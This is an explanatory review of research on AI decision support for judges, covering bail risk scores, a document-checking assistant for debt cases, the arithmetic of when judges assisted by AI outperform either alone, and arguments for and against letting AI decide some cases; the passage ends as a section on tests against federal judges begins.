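# AI Decision Support for Judges: Do Assisted Humans Outperform Humans or AI Alone?

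## What AI support for judges is and how its value is tested

AI decision support for judges is software that estimates a risk, finds law, checks documents or drafts text for a person who then makes the official decision. That person, called an "adjudicator" here, may be a judge or, for example, a government employee who rules on benefit claims. Statistical risk scores have informed sentencing and probation since the 1990s. Assistants that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came much later, and courts are still trying them out. People who build or buy either kind of software mostly hope that adjudicators will decide better with it than without it. Whether adjudicators with the software also decide better than the software alone is a separate question that can have a different answer.

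### Where AI enters a case

To decide a case, a judge finds the facts, identifies the rule, applies it and gives reasons. In a dispute over a tenant's deposit, for example, she has to find out whether the carpet was already stained when the tenant moved in, look up what the law lets a landlord deduct, work out what that means for this carpet, and write down reasons that both parties and a higher court can check. In practice the steps are less orderly, because the rule determines which facts matter and a new fact can bring in a different rule.

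Software can help at each step. It can transcribe a hearing or build a timeline from the file, search for statutes and earlier cases, recommend an outcome or flag a missing document, and draft the text of the decision. In the United States, federal judges use AI mostly to look things up. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of these judges, and 112 responded. Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that 30% had used AI for legal research, 15.5% for document review and 7.3% for summaries. Only 1.8%, or about two judges, had used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents. These figures are rough because more than three quarters of the sample did not respond. Some uses are improvised. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, told a conference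 that he had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

Most of the research concerns two families of tools. One is the risk score, a statistical estimate, based on recorded facts such as age and criminal history, of how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA gives the judge three numbers about an arrested person: the risk of failing to appear in court, of new criminal activity, and of new violent criminal activity. It does not use race or gender as inputs. A fixed formula then combines the three numbers with other information, such as the county's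 resources, to recommend either setting cash bail or releasing the person on a signature alone. A computer scientist would call little of this AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, reports that the PSA's weights seem to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a language model assistant that they built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County and tested on law students. It checks the papers in a debt collection case, which average about 55 pages, against a list of legal requirements. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting quotes or tables in the original document. A member of the court's staff then verifies the recommendation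 and decides.

The highlighted quotes matter because a language model by itself answers from patterns learned in training and can produce a fluent reference to a case that does not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. This reduces invention but does not end it, because the search can miss the controlling case and the model can misstate a passage. The Los Angeles assistant follows a stricter order. It picks out quotes from the file, verifies them, and only then generates an explanation from them. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and its citations together.

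### Routine and complex cases

How much AI can help a judge depends on the case. In *Courts and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the retired Dutch judge Dory Reiling sorts court work by how complex the information is and how predictable the outcome is. Much of it is simple and predictable. In an ordinary Dutch divorce, for example, the spouses bring an agreement and the judge checks that it is lawful.

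A case is routine when the law specifies in advance what the file must contain and a careful reader can check whether it is there. The standard example is a default judgment, in which the court rules for the party that sued because the other side never answered. In the Los Angeles cases, the company that bought the debt must, among other things, supply a contract or monthly statement that shows the debtor's agreement, attach a declaration signed under penalty of perjury, and file within four years of the last payment. A case is complex when the parties contest the facts, when the legal standard is open (the "best interests of the child", "reasonable" care), or when the decision trades one value against another. A custody dispute often has all three features.

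The distinction applies to issues more than to types of case. A routine debt claim stops being routine when the defendant appears and says someone forged the signature. Bail fits neither category well. The hearing may be short and the recorded facts few, but the judge has to guess what a person will do next and weigh that person's liberty against other people's safety.

Even routine cases decided by checklist leave some room for judgment, or at least for mistakes. Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to apply written guidelines to 188 of the debt cases. The students agreed with one another 88% of the time on whether the file proved the date of the last payment, and so whether the claim was in time. They agreed completely on two other requirements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where the students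 found any failures, indicating moderate to substantial agreement.

### Three arrangements

A court can divide the work between an adjudicator and software in three ways. In the human-alone arrangement, the adjudicator decides unaided. In human-with-AI, she decides after receiving the software's advice. In AI-alone, the court takes the software's output as the decision. A study that compares only the first two can show augmentation, meaning that human-with-AI does better than human-alone. Synergy is harder to show because it requires human-with-AI to do better than both human-alone and AI-alone.

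*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the gap with an experiment from outside the law. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews and, in a separate task, classified pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's advice, which is a large augmentation but still less accurate than the AI alone. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the advice, a hypothesis that fits both results.

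They also pooled 106 experiments of this kind. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on a standardised scale (Hedges' g), a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023 and drew on doctors, students and online workers, so they are weak evidence about judges using a current language model. They do show that augmentation without synergy is common.

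Whether a court should focus on augmentation or synergy depends on what the law allows. Where the law requires a human decision, the court cannot use AI alone, so augmentation is the practical test. Synergy becomes important when a legislature or court considers letting the software decide some cases, because someone then has to show what a human judge adds.

### Three questions that need separate answers

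Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on risk scores by three questions: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than the human, and whether it improves the human's decisions. Much of the disagreement about these tools seems to come from treating a favorable answer to one question as evidence of a favorable answer to the next.

Their framework shows why the inference fails. The tool predicts from recorded facts, X, such as age, charges and earlier convictions. A judge has X too, but she also has U, case-specific information that never reaches the database, such as a defendant's expression of remorse. Noise, ε, also affects her prediction, and it comes from tiredness and from cues that stand out but predict little. The tool's prediction is thus f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε). She can predict better than a good tool if U is informative enough, but worse than even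 a crude one if ε dominates.

Prediction research usually reports the AUC, which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who went on to reoffend than to a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, so these tools predict moderately well. The AUC does not show how a judge would have ranked the same people.

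Even if a tool is more accurate than the judges, its advice may not improve their decisions. They may ignore it, or override it (depart from the recommendation) in exactly the cases where it was right. They may also accept the prediction and decide as before, because a sentence depends on desert and deterrence as well as on risk. In the bird experiment, by contrast, the AI was less accurate than the people but still improved their accuracy, because its mistakes were partly different from theirs. A court that rejected every tool less accurate than its judges would miss this kind of help.

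### False positives, false negatives and missing outcomes

To say that a decision improved, a researcher needs to know which decisions were wrong. Bail makes the difficulty easy to see. Imagine 100 arrested people, of whom 80 would behave if released and 20 would miss court or commit a new crime. The judge releases 70 and sets cash bail for 30. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Would behave if released | Would not behave if released |
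|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 60 (correct) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Judge sets cash bail | 20 (false positives) | 10 (correct) |

A false positive is a person who faces bail unnecessarily. A false negative is a person who misses court or offends after the judge releases them. The judge in the table is right 70 times out of 100. A judge who released everybody would be right 80 times, so raw accuracy can be misleading when missed court dates and offenses are rare.

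The ranking depends on how much weight each error gets. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a false negative (a wrongful release) as a loss of 1 and let the loss from a false positive (unnecessary bail) vary. If the two losses are equal, the judge's total is 10 + 20 = 30, against 20 for releasing everybody. If a false positive counts a quarter as much, her total is 10 + 5 = 15, which is better than releasing everybody. The totals are equal when it counts half as much. Data can't determine the right weight, so somebody has to choose it. The same is true of the cut-off at which a risk score becomes a recommendation of bail, because a lower cut-off means fewer false negatives but more false positives.

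The example so far has assumed that the whole table is known, but in a real court the bottom row is blank. The judge set bail for those 30 people, so nobody learns how they would have behaved on simple release. Some will pay and go free, but having money at stake may change how they behave. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes appear in the data. From the records alone, the judge's false positives could number anywhere from 0 to 30. Assuming that the 30 resemble released people with the same age and record does not solve the problem, because the judge may have set bail for reasons missing from the database.

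The two errors also harm different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses the example of loans, where a default appears in the lender's accounts but a wrong refusal harms the applicant and goes unrecorded. Similarly, bail statistics count released people who reoffend but not people who were jailed unnecessarily.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem. Suppose 200 arrested people are randomly split into two groups of 100, and the judge receives the score for only one group. Without the score, she releases 70 people, of whom 60 behave and 10 do not, as before. With it, she releases 75, of whom 63 behave and 12 do not, so there are two more false negatives. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. Three more of them were released in the second group,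 so three fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. The number of false positives in each group is still unknown, but the difference between the groups is known, and overall the judge made one fewer error with the score. A real trial would need many more people to distinguish this difference from chance. It would also have to keep defendants from learning whether the judge had the score, since knowing could change their behaviour.

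This method does not work for evaluating AI alone. The records show who was right when the score recommends bail and the judge releases the person, but not when the score recommends release and the judge sets bail. If there are 12 people in the latter situation, following the score might avoid 12 of the judge's errors or introduce 12 new ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compute the narrowest range that the data allow, which is sometimes narrow enough to give an answer. Researchers without a trial have used courts that assign cases at random to strict and lenient judges, because the lenient judges' releases show how some of the people detained by strict judges would have behaved.

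All of this defines a correct decision by what the person would do if released, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge is a narrow definition. For example, imposing bail on someone who would skip court with or without it counts as correct, although the bail achieves nothing.

### What the usual measures leave out

Document checks avoid the missing-outcome problem because an expert can read every file, whatever the court decided. Researchers then measure accuracy against the experts' labels. In Los Angeles, three law students labelled each requirement, and the majority answer counted as correct. Whether a label is correct depends on how the law is interpreted. Several judges at that court are considering a stricter view of the hearsay rules (the limits on second-hand evidence), and adopting it could change some of the correct answers. In a custody dispute, competent judges may disagree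 for good reasons, so a majority of experts does not establish a correct answer.

Later misconduct is the main measure of bail and parole decisions. But rearrest partly reflects where the police are active, and many crimes never come to their attention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider failure to appear in court more reliable, since it depends much less on police resources.

Appeals are a limited test of legal quality because they depend on somebody appealing. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed in Los Angeles, so a low rate of appeal there would be very little evidence that the decisions were sound. Appeal courts also tend to defer to the trial judge on the facts, where many errors arise.

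Speed is easy to measure, but its importance is easily overrated. The law students took an average of 14.1 minutes to work through a debt case, while Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's own attorneys have about four. Software that cuts the time further might free an attorney to read the doubtful files properly, or it might let her approve more files without reading them. Timing data alone are not enough to tell which is happening.

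Consistency is more clearly a benefit, at least where similar cases get different results. Studies of asylum decisions have found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random. A fixed formula would remove such differences, but it would also repeat its own mistakes. Reiling describes a simple online form that British courts used to work out what divorcing spouses could afford to pay. From April 2011 to January 2012, and from April 2014 to December 2015, the form added debts to a person's assets instead of subtracting them, affecting 3,638 cases.

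## The case for judges assisted by AI

The case for giving judges AI assistance while leaving the decision to them rests on two claims: unaided judges make many mistakes that help could prevent, and software makes different mistakes, so a judge and a program can each catch some of the other's. Researchers have documented the first claim fairly well. The second is harder to establish, and simple arithmetic shows how much it requires of the judge.

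### How unaided judges go wrong

Anchoring is the tendency of a number to influence later estimates, even when it is irrelevant to the question. For example, a judge may give a longer sentence if the prosecutor asks for ten years than if the prosecutor asks for five. Researchers usually test for this by giving judges different versions of a vignette, a short written case, with one detail changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list vignette experiments that found anchoring in jurors and professional judges. Others found hindsight bias (treating an outcome as foreseeable because it happened) and bias against people from other groups.

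A vignette leaves out the lawyers and the hearing, so it is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size in court. Records of real cases help a little. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whom Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, used errors people made in calculating guideline sentences, and their results are consistent with anchoring. This slightly complicates the case for AI assistance, because an AI recommendation can also act as an anchor.

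Asylum judges who are randomly assigned cases get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so the extreme differences in their decisions must come mostly from the judges themselves. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) also found that asylum grants and refusals alternate more often than they should. Some judges may feel, like gamblers at a roulette table, that a refusal is due after a few grants.

Judges can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may weigh wrongful release and unnecessary detention differently. If this were the only reason they disagreed, a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge detains, plus the next riskiest people. But in a bail study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that strict judges detained extra people from across the range of predicted risk. Judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk at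 nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people facing minor charges and treating low-risk people facing serious ones as dangerous.

Those risks are an algorithm's predictions, and the judges may have had information the algorithm lacked. Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data under weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, and still estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

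Judges also appear to use fewer facts than they say they do. In US trademark cases, federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two brands. Beebe (2006) found that two of them, the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the goods, seemed to drive the results. Dhami and Ayton (2001) found that a two-factor rule best described how 75.5% of the participants in their bail experiment decided. These findings suggest that people are poor at working through long lists, which software can do. They do not show that the decisions were bad, since short rules can be surprisingly accurate.

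AI assistants could also reduce delay. In June 2026 the British government announced them for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) presents the tools as an answer to record backlogs. Vos (2026), then Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, argued in his speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that AI will make justice quicker and cheaper. He also warned that courts with large backlogs will face the most pressure to adopt machine-made decisions, even in types of case they don't suit. A trial of an AI assistant in Pakistan's courts has since tested its effect on a backlog.

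### Why software might make different mistakes

The argument from different errors builds on Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's distinction between recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise. Two defendants with the same record get the same risk score, regardless of the judge or the time of day. Ideally, the score would make the judge's reading of the record more consistent, and she would correct the score when she knew something relevant that it left out.

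Kleinberg and colleagues found striking evidence of noise in judges' decisions. They trained a model to predict those decisions, then simulated what would happen if the model decided instead. In the simulation, the model reduced crime more than the judges it imitated did. Such a model learns a judge's usual policy and drops her departures from it, so the departures presumably did more harm than good. This should worry supporters of AI assistance a little, because the departures included any use the judges made of unrecorded facts.

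Some judges make good use of facts beyond the algorithm's score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) compared 62 judges and found a subset who did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm also looked beyond the score, but they were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is not a very good predictor of misconduct. With so few judges, the result is suggestive at best.

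Language models can read police reports and transcripts, so they have access to some of the facts that a risk score misses. But they are less consistent than a fixed formula, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, told City of London lawyers that these systems do not answer the same question in the same way every time, in a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). A court would therefore have to test a language model for consistency before relying on it.

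An adviser's accuracy is in any case a poor guide to how much it helps. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of information as the amount by which it could reduce the expected loss from bad decisions, if somebody used it perfectly. Write v(H) for the value of what the person knows and v(A, H) for the value of that knowledge together with the AI's advice. The advice is then worth

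v(A, H) − v(H)

to this person, which can be much more or much less than the AI is worth by itself. In one of their examples, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor nor the AI can ever become confident enough, alone, to start treatment. If the two draw on different evidence, their combined evidence may be enough. The AI would then be useless alone and very useful to the doctor.

But people do not use advice perfectly, so the real gain is the quantity above minus a penalty for misusing the advice. If the penalty is larger than that quantity, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

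### How good the judge has to be

The same trade-off can be put in terms of right and wrong answers. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. When it is right, the judge who has seen its answer also ends up right with probability k, because she keeps the answer. When it is wrong, she ends up right with probability c, because she corrects it. Her accuracy with the AI is

ak + (1 − a)c.

This formula is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any task in which answers are right or wrong. Human-with-AI beats AI-alone when the total is greater than a, which rearranges to

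(1 − a)c > a(1 − k).

The left side is the share of all cases in which the judge corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which she replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Synergy requires the left side to be larger. It also requires the judge to do better than she would unaided, which is usually the easier test if the AI is more accurate than she is.

The table assumes a judge who corrects half of the AI's errors, so c = 0.5. The last column gives the break-even point, the share of the AI's right answers that she can change to wrong ones before her decisions are no more accurate than the AI's.

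| AI accuracy | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the judge corrects | AI's right answers per 1,000 cases | Share she can spoil before breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 980 | 1.0% |

The judge is equally good at catching errors in every row. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that she might wrongly change. Even if she caught every error made by the 98% system, wrongly changing about 2% of its correct answers would cancel the gain. The argument for synergy therefore gets harder to sustain as models improve, unless judges also get better at knowing when to leave an answer alone.

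The formula also applies to the two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reported. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People with AI advice were right on 90% of the bird pictures, so they must have been right on at least 63% of the pictures that the AI got wrong. They were right on 69% of the hotel reviews, so they must have been wrong on at least 5% of the reviews that the AI got right, and on more than that if they corrected any of its errors.

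A court that falls short of the condition may still be better off with the AI. For example, a judge might be right 75% of the time alone and use an AI that is right 80% of the time. If she corrects half of its errors and wrongly overrides 15% of its right answers, her accuracy with it is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 78%. That is worse than the AI alone but better than the judge alone. Where the law requires a human decision, supporters of assistance only need to show that it makes the judge more accurate than she was without it.

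How often judges override the AI reveals very little about whether they improve its decisions. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and a judge overrides it in 20. She gets all 100 right if she overrides only its errors, but 60 right if she overrides only its correct answers. The result depends on whether people can distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones and act on the difference, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) argues. They may not be able to. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's suggestions gave people no meaningful gain on the questions the model got wrong.

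### When both make the same mistake

The maximum value of c also depends on how much the judge's errors overlap with the AI's. Suppose the judge alone is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 87%, and that she can only choose between her answer and the AI's. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.13 = 2.6% of cases. If she always chose the correct answer when one was available, she would be right about 97% of the time. If she also errs in every case the AI gets wrong, both are wrong in 13% of cases, and she can be right at most 87% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

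Even with independent errors, the judge would probably end up well below 97% accuracy. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, she and the AI would disagree in 278, with the AI right in 174 and the judge right in 104. To reach 97%, she would have to defer to the AI in most of these cases, without knowing which ones. Suppose she insists on her own answer in 60% of the disagreements where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. Compared with the AI alone, she gains 62 correct answers and loses 35, which brings accuracy to about 90%. This is synergy, but only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

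Shared errors are also hard to notice. If a judge and an AI are both wrong about a yes-or-no decision, their answers match, and the judge may well take this as confirmation.

Amin and colleagues treat overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. In their model, people risk counting shared evidence twice. At a bail hearing, for instance, a judge might raise her estimate of the risk because the defendant has three earlier convictions, then raise it again because the risk score is high, even though the score may be high because of the same convictions.

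In the model, the effect of assistance depends on the degree of overlap. If overlap is low, even a person who double-counts does better with the AI's advice. If it is intermediate, advice from a weak AI makes that person's decisions worse, and only a more capable system helps. If it is high, either the judge alone or the AI alone always outperforms the assisted judge. In all three cases, AI alone eventually performs best if the AI keeps improving but people's use of it does not. The model is theoretical and built around one kind of human error, so it cannot supply a date or a threshold for real courts. It does mean that supporters of assistance are relying on judges learning to use the tools better.

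Amin and colleagues also find that overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as its pool of sources is fixed. If so, overlap depends largely on the type of case. It should be lower at a bail hearing, where the judge meets the defendant and can observe things that a risk score leaves out. In a debt case decided on the papers, the court attorney and the software read the same 55 pages, and there may be no unrecorded facts. The attorney can still help, but only because people and programs make different mistakes. She might skip a page at the end of the day, and the program might misread a table.

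### Dividing the work

Supporters therefore propose different uses of AI for different cases. In routine cases, the software checks the file against the legal requirements and a person reviews the results. The Los Angeles assistant is designed for this, and its highlighted quotes let the attorney look straight at the evidence. If the software marks a declaration as signed, for example, the attorney can look at the signature. This should make it easier to correct the software's wrong answers and leave its right ones alone.

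In complex cases, the judge does the reasoning and uses AI to find material or to test what she has written. Birss said in the April speech that once he has finished a judgment, he asks a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot to find any internal inconsistencies. He does not always agree with the results, but they have led him to clarify the wording of draft judgments. "It makes me produce better judgments," he said, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. He acknowledged that clerks and assistants can do a similar job, but the software takes seconds.

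The order of work seems important here because Birss reaches and explains his conclusion before he consults the AI, so its answer cannot anchor his first view of the case. Each suggestion also refers to a text that he wrote and can check. The AI is therefore unlikely to spoil a good judgment. However, this example is one judge's account of his own work, and judges are not the best people to assess whether their judgments have improved.

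English judges also use AI to suggest what to remove from a judgment before publication so that readers cannot identify the people in it. Some told Birss or his colleagues that the AI had picked out details they would not have thought of.

A combination of harmless-looking facts can identify a person as surely as a name can. Anyone would think to remove the name, but a judge who knows the case well may overlook the combination. This is a small but clear example of a person and a program making different mistakes.

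Legal research is a harder case for this division of labour. Lee, in *Seven key insights*, quotes Birss's view that AI can be handy for reminding a judge of something she once knew, but is "a poor and unsafe tool" for answering a question whose right answer she could not recognise. In the formula, c is close to zero for such questions. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* notes that updated guidance for judges accepts AI for summarising text and administration, but warns against it for legal research or analysis. Yet the Ministry of Justice's Crown Court trial of AI assistants includes legal research, according to Scottish Legal News's *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* (2026).

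A judge can read the cases an AI tool finds and decide whether they apply, but the tool may miss others, so AI research is safest as an addition to her own search. Helping with legal reasoning is more demanding for the software. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) identifies determining the applicable rule and applying it to the facts as the most challenging parts of adjudication for an AI system. A judge in a complex case would also most want a second opinion on these two steps.

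### The position of the judiciary in England and Wales

On October 9, 2026, the judges of England and Wales adopted a version of this view as policy. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, courts will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Birss issued the statement as lead judge for AI, a month before he succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls.

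The central rule is that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (2026). For everything else, judges must review, verify and approve each AI output they use, and they remain fully accountable for it. They may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. A steering group under the lead AI judge assesses new products and new uses before they go ahead.

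The judiciary had already run pilots, mostly on lower-risk work such as transcription, summaries, redaction and building chronologies. According to the statement quoted in Rose (2026), *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, the pilots also tested the tools' reliability and "the degree of human checking required". That is the right thing to test, because the statement makes checking a duty but this does not by itself make anyone good at it, so c could be high or low in a court that follows every rule.

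Checking AI output also uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. A judge can verify a chronology fairly quickly if each entry cites a page in the file. But to verify that a summary omits nothing important, she may have to read the whole document. A court that wants both speed and full verification will have to use AI for tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it.

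Accuracy is only part of the reason for keeping judges in charge. Vos argued in April that people will still need human judges to hear final appeals about their basic rights and to develop the law as society changes. He also thought that people need time, and other people's help, to understand and accept a decision that a machine made in moments, and that justice depends on public confidence as much as on exact outcomes. None of these reasons requires the judge to be more accurate than the software, so they would hold even if she failed the test for synergy. But Vos does not think they apply equally to every case. He expects machines to decide many routine disputes as reliably as human judges, at first only where the parties agree to it. This goes further than the position statement allows.

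## The case for letting AI decide some cases alone

Some writers go further than Vos and argue that giving a judge the final say can make a good program's decisions worse. If they are right, a court that insists on human control makes more wrong decisions and takes longer to reach them.

A judge's overrides can make decisions less accurate than the program's alone. Suppose a program is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and a judge overrides it in 20% of them, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. She turns a fifth of its right answers into wrong ones and corrects a fifth of its errors, so her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Even if the program is right 95% of the time and she overrides it in only 5% of cases, accuracy falls to 90.5%. Overrides of this kind reduce accuracy whenever the program is right more than half the time.

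Some bail judges seem to override algorithmic recommendations almost at random. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them chose no better than chance. The other 10% complicate the case for letting the algorithm decide alone, because a court could let those judges keep the last word if it had a reliable way to identify them.

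### The argument for AI judges

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), written before ChatGPT existed, is a thought experiment about what should follow if a program could one day write legal opinions as well as judges do. Volokh argues that a court should evaluate the program by its output, regardless of how it works, and compare it with the average judge it would replace. He proposes a test in which the program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts rates the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. He would consider the program good enough for the job if it does at least as well as the average judge.

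Volokh compares making an AI assistant a judge to promoting a junior lawyer. A law firm reviews every brief she writes until it trusts her enough to make her a partner and mostly stops reviewing them. The program would start by drafting opinions for judges. If they almost never had to revise its drafts, and it also passed the blind test, Volokh sees no good reason for "leaving its judgments subject to constant editing by a human judge". Human editors have prejudices and may favor a charismatic litigant, a lawyer who gave money to their election campaign, or someone with a sad but legally irrelevant life story. He accepts that American courts would need constitutional amendments before they could appoint such a program, and he takes the risk of hacking seriously.

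The promotion record is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges who rarely revise a program's drafts may have stopped reading them carefully. The blind test avoids this problem, but it counts an opinion as correct if it persuades the panel. Volokh defends this standard by arguing that most legal questions have no objective answer key, so the best anyone can do is choose evaluators they trust. People choose human judges in much the same way. But a program that can write a winning brief for either side might also persuade a panel of the wrong result. For questions of fact, Volokh would instead test the program on recorded testimony in cases where the organisers know the truth.

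A more recent defense comes from textualism, the view that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a law's words. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country founded in 2030 whose legislators write the laws and whose state-sponsored language model applies them. The model can also give advisory opinions, so people could find out whether something is legal before they do it. Kieffaber thinks that any real textualist has to welcome such a system. His argument depends on models reading legal words reliably, and the evidence on that is mixed.

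Advocates of AI judging can cite several studies in which a program outperformed judges, but the researchers who ran them do not necessarily support AI judging. Eric Posner, a law professor who co-wrote two of these studies, doubts that AI will displace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, he said he would want a person to decide a very close case: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports the lecture.

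### Bail decisions without the judge

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that New York City's bail judges often misjudged risk, and also simulated what would happen if an algorithm chose whom to release. They trained a model on the records of people whom judges had released, including the charge, the criminal history and whether the person came back to court. The model uses gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each focused on the errors of the earlier ones (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi). For each new defendant, the model estimates the probability of a missed court date.

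No one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. The model then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and outcomes are known for all of them. If 8 of these 80 missed court, compared with 11 of the strict judge's 80, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing which additional defendants to detain.

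This comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, but it does not quite test AI alone, because a human judge has already jailed ten people before the model starts. For a fuller simulation, the researchers let the model rank everybody, including those judges had jailed, and filled in the missing outcomes from released people with similar records. In this simulation, the city could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, since New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

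The true gains would be smaller if the judges had noticed something at the hearings that made the jailed defendants riskier than their records suggest. The figures are also weak evidence about the tools that courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the other tools are simpler formulas, and in the Dane County trial, following the PSA alone generally led to worse decisions than the judges made.

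*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) offers a way to find the cases where replacing a judge makes the most sense. The method looks for decisions that no weighting of unnecessary detentions against missed court dates could justify. Suppose a judge releases people from one group, 40% of whom then miss court, and detains people from another group, at most 25% of whom would have missed it. The upper limit comes from releases by more lenient judges. Someone who cares most about avoiding unnecessary detention could defend releasing the first group, and someone who cares most about preventing missed court dates could defend detaining the second, but no single weighting can justify both decisions. Unless the judge has some other reason to treat the groups differently, she has misjudged the risk.

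Rambachan used a test of this kind to estimate that at least 20% of the New York judges make systematic mistakes. He then simulated replacing judges with an algorithm. Where judges made such mistakes, replacing them was at least as good as keeping them. Elsewhere the case for replacement was less clear, because a judge who makes no detectable mistakes may have useful information that the algorithm lacks. His results therefore support letting AI decide alone for particular judges and kinds of defendant more than for bail as a whole.

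### Two tests against federal judges

A bail decision depends largely on a prediction, which can be partly checked against later events. Most other decisions depend on applying the law to facts. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how well language models do this by giving them a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016).

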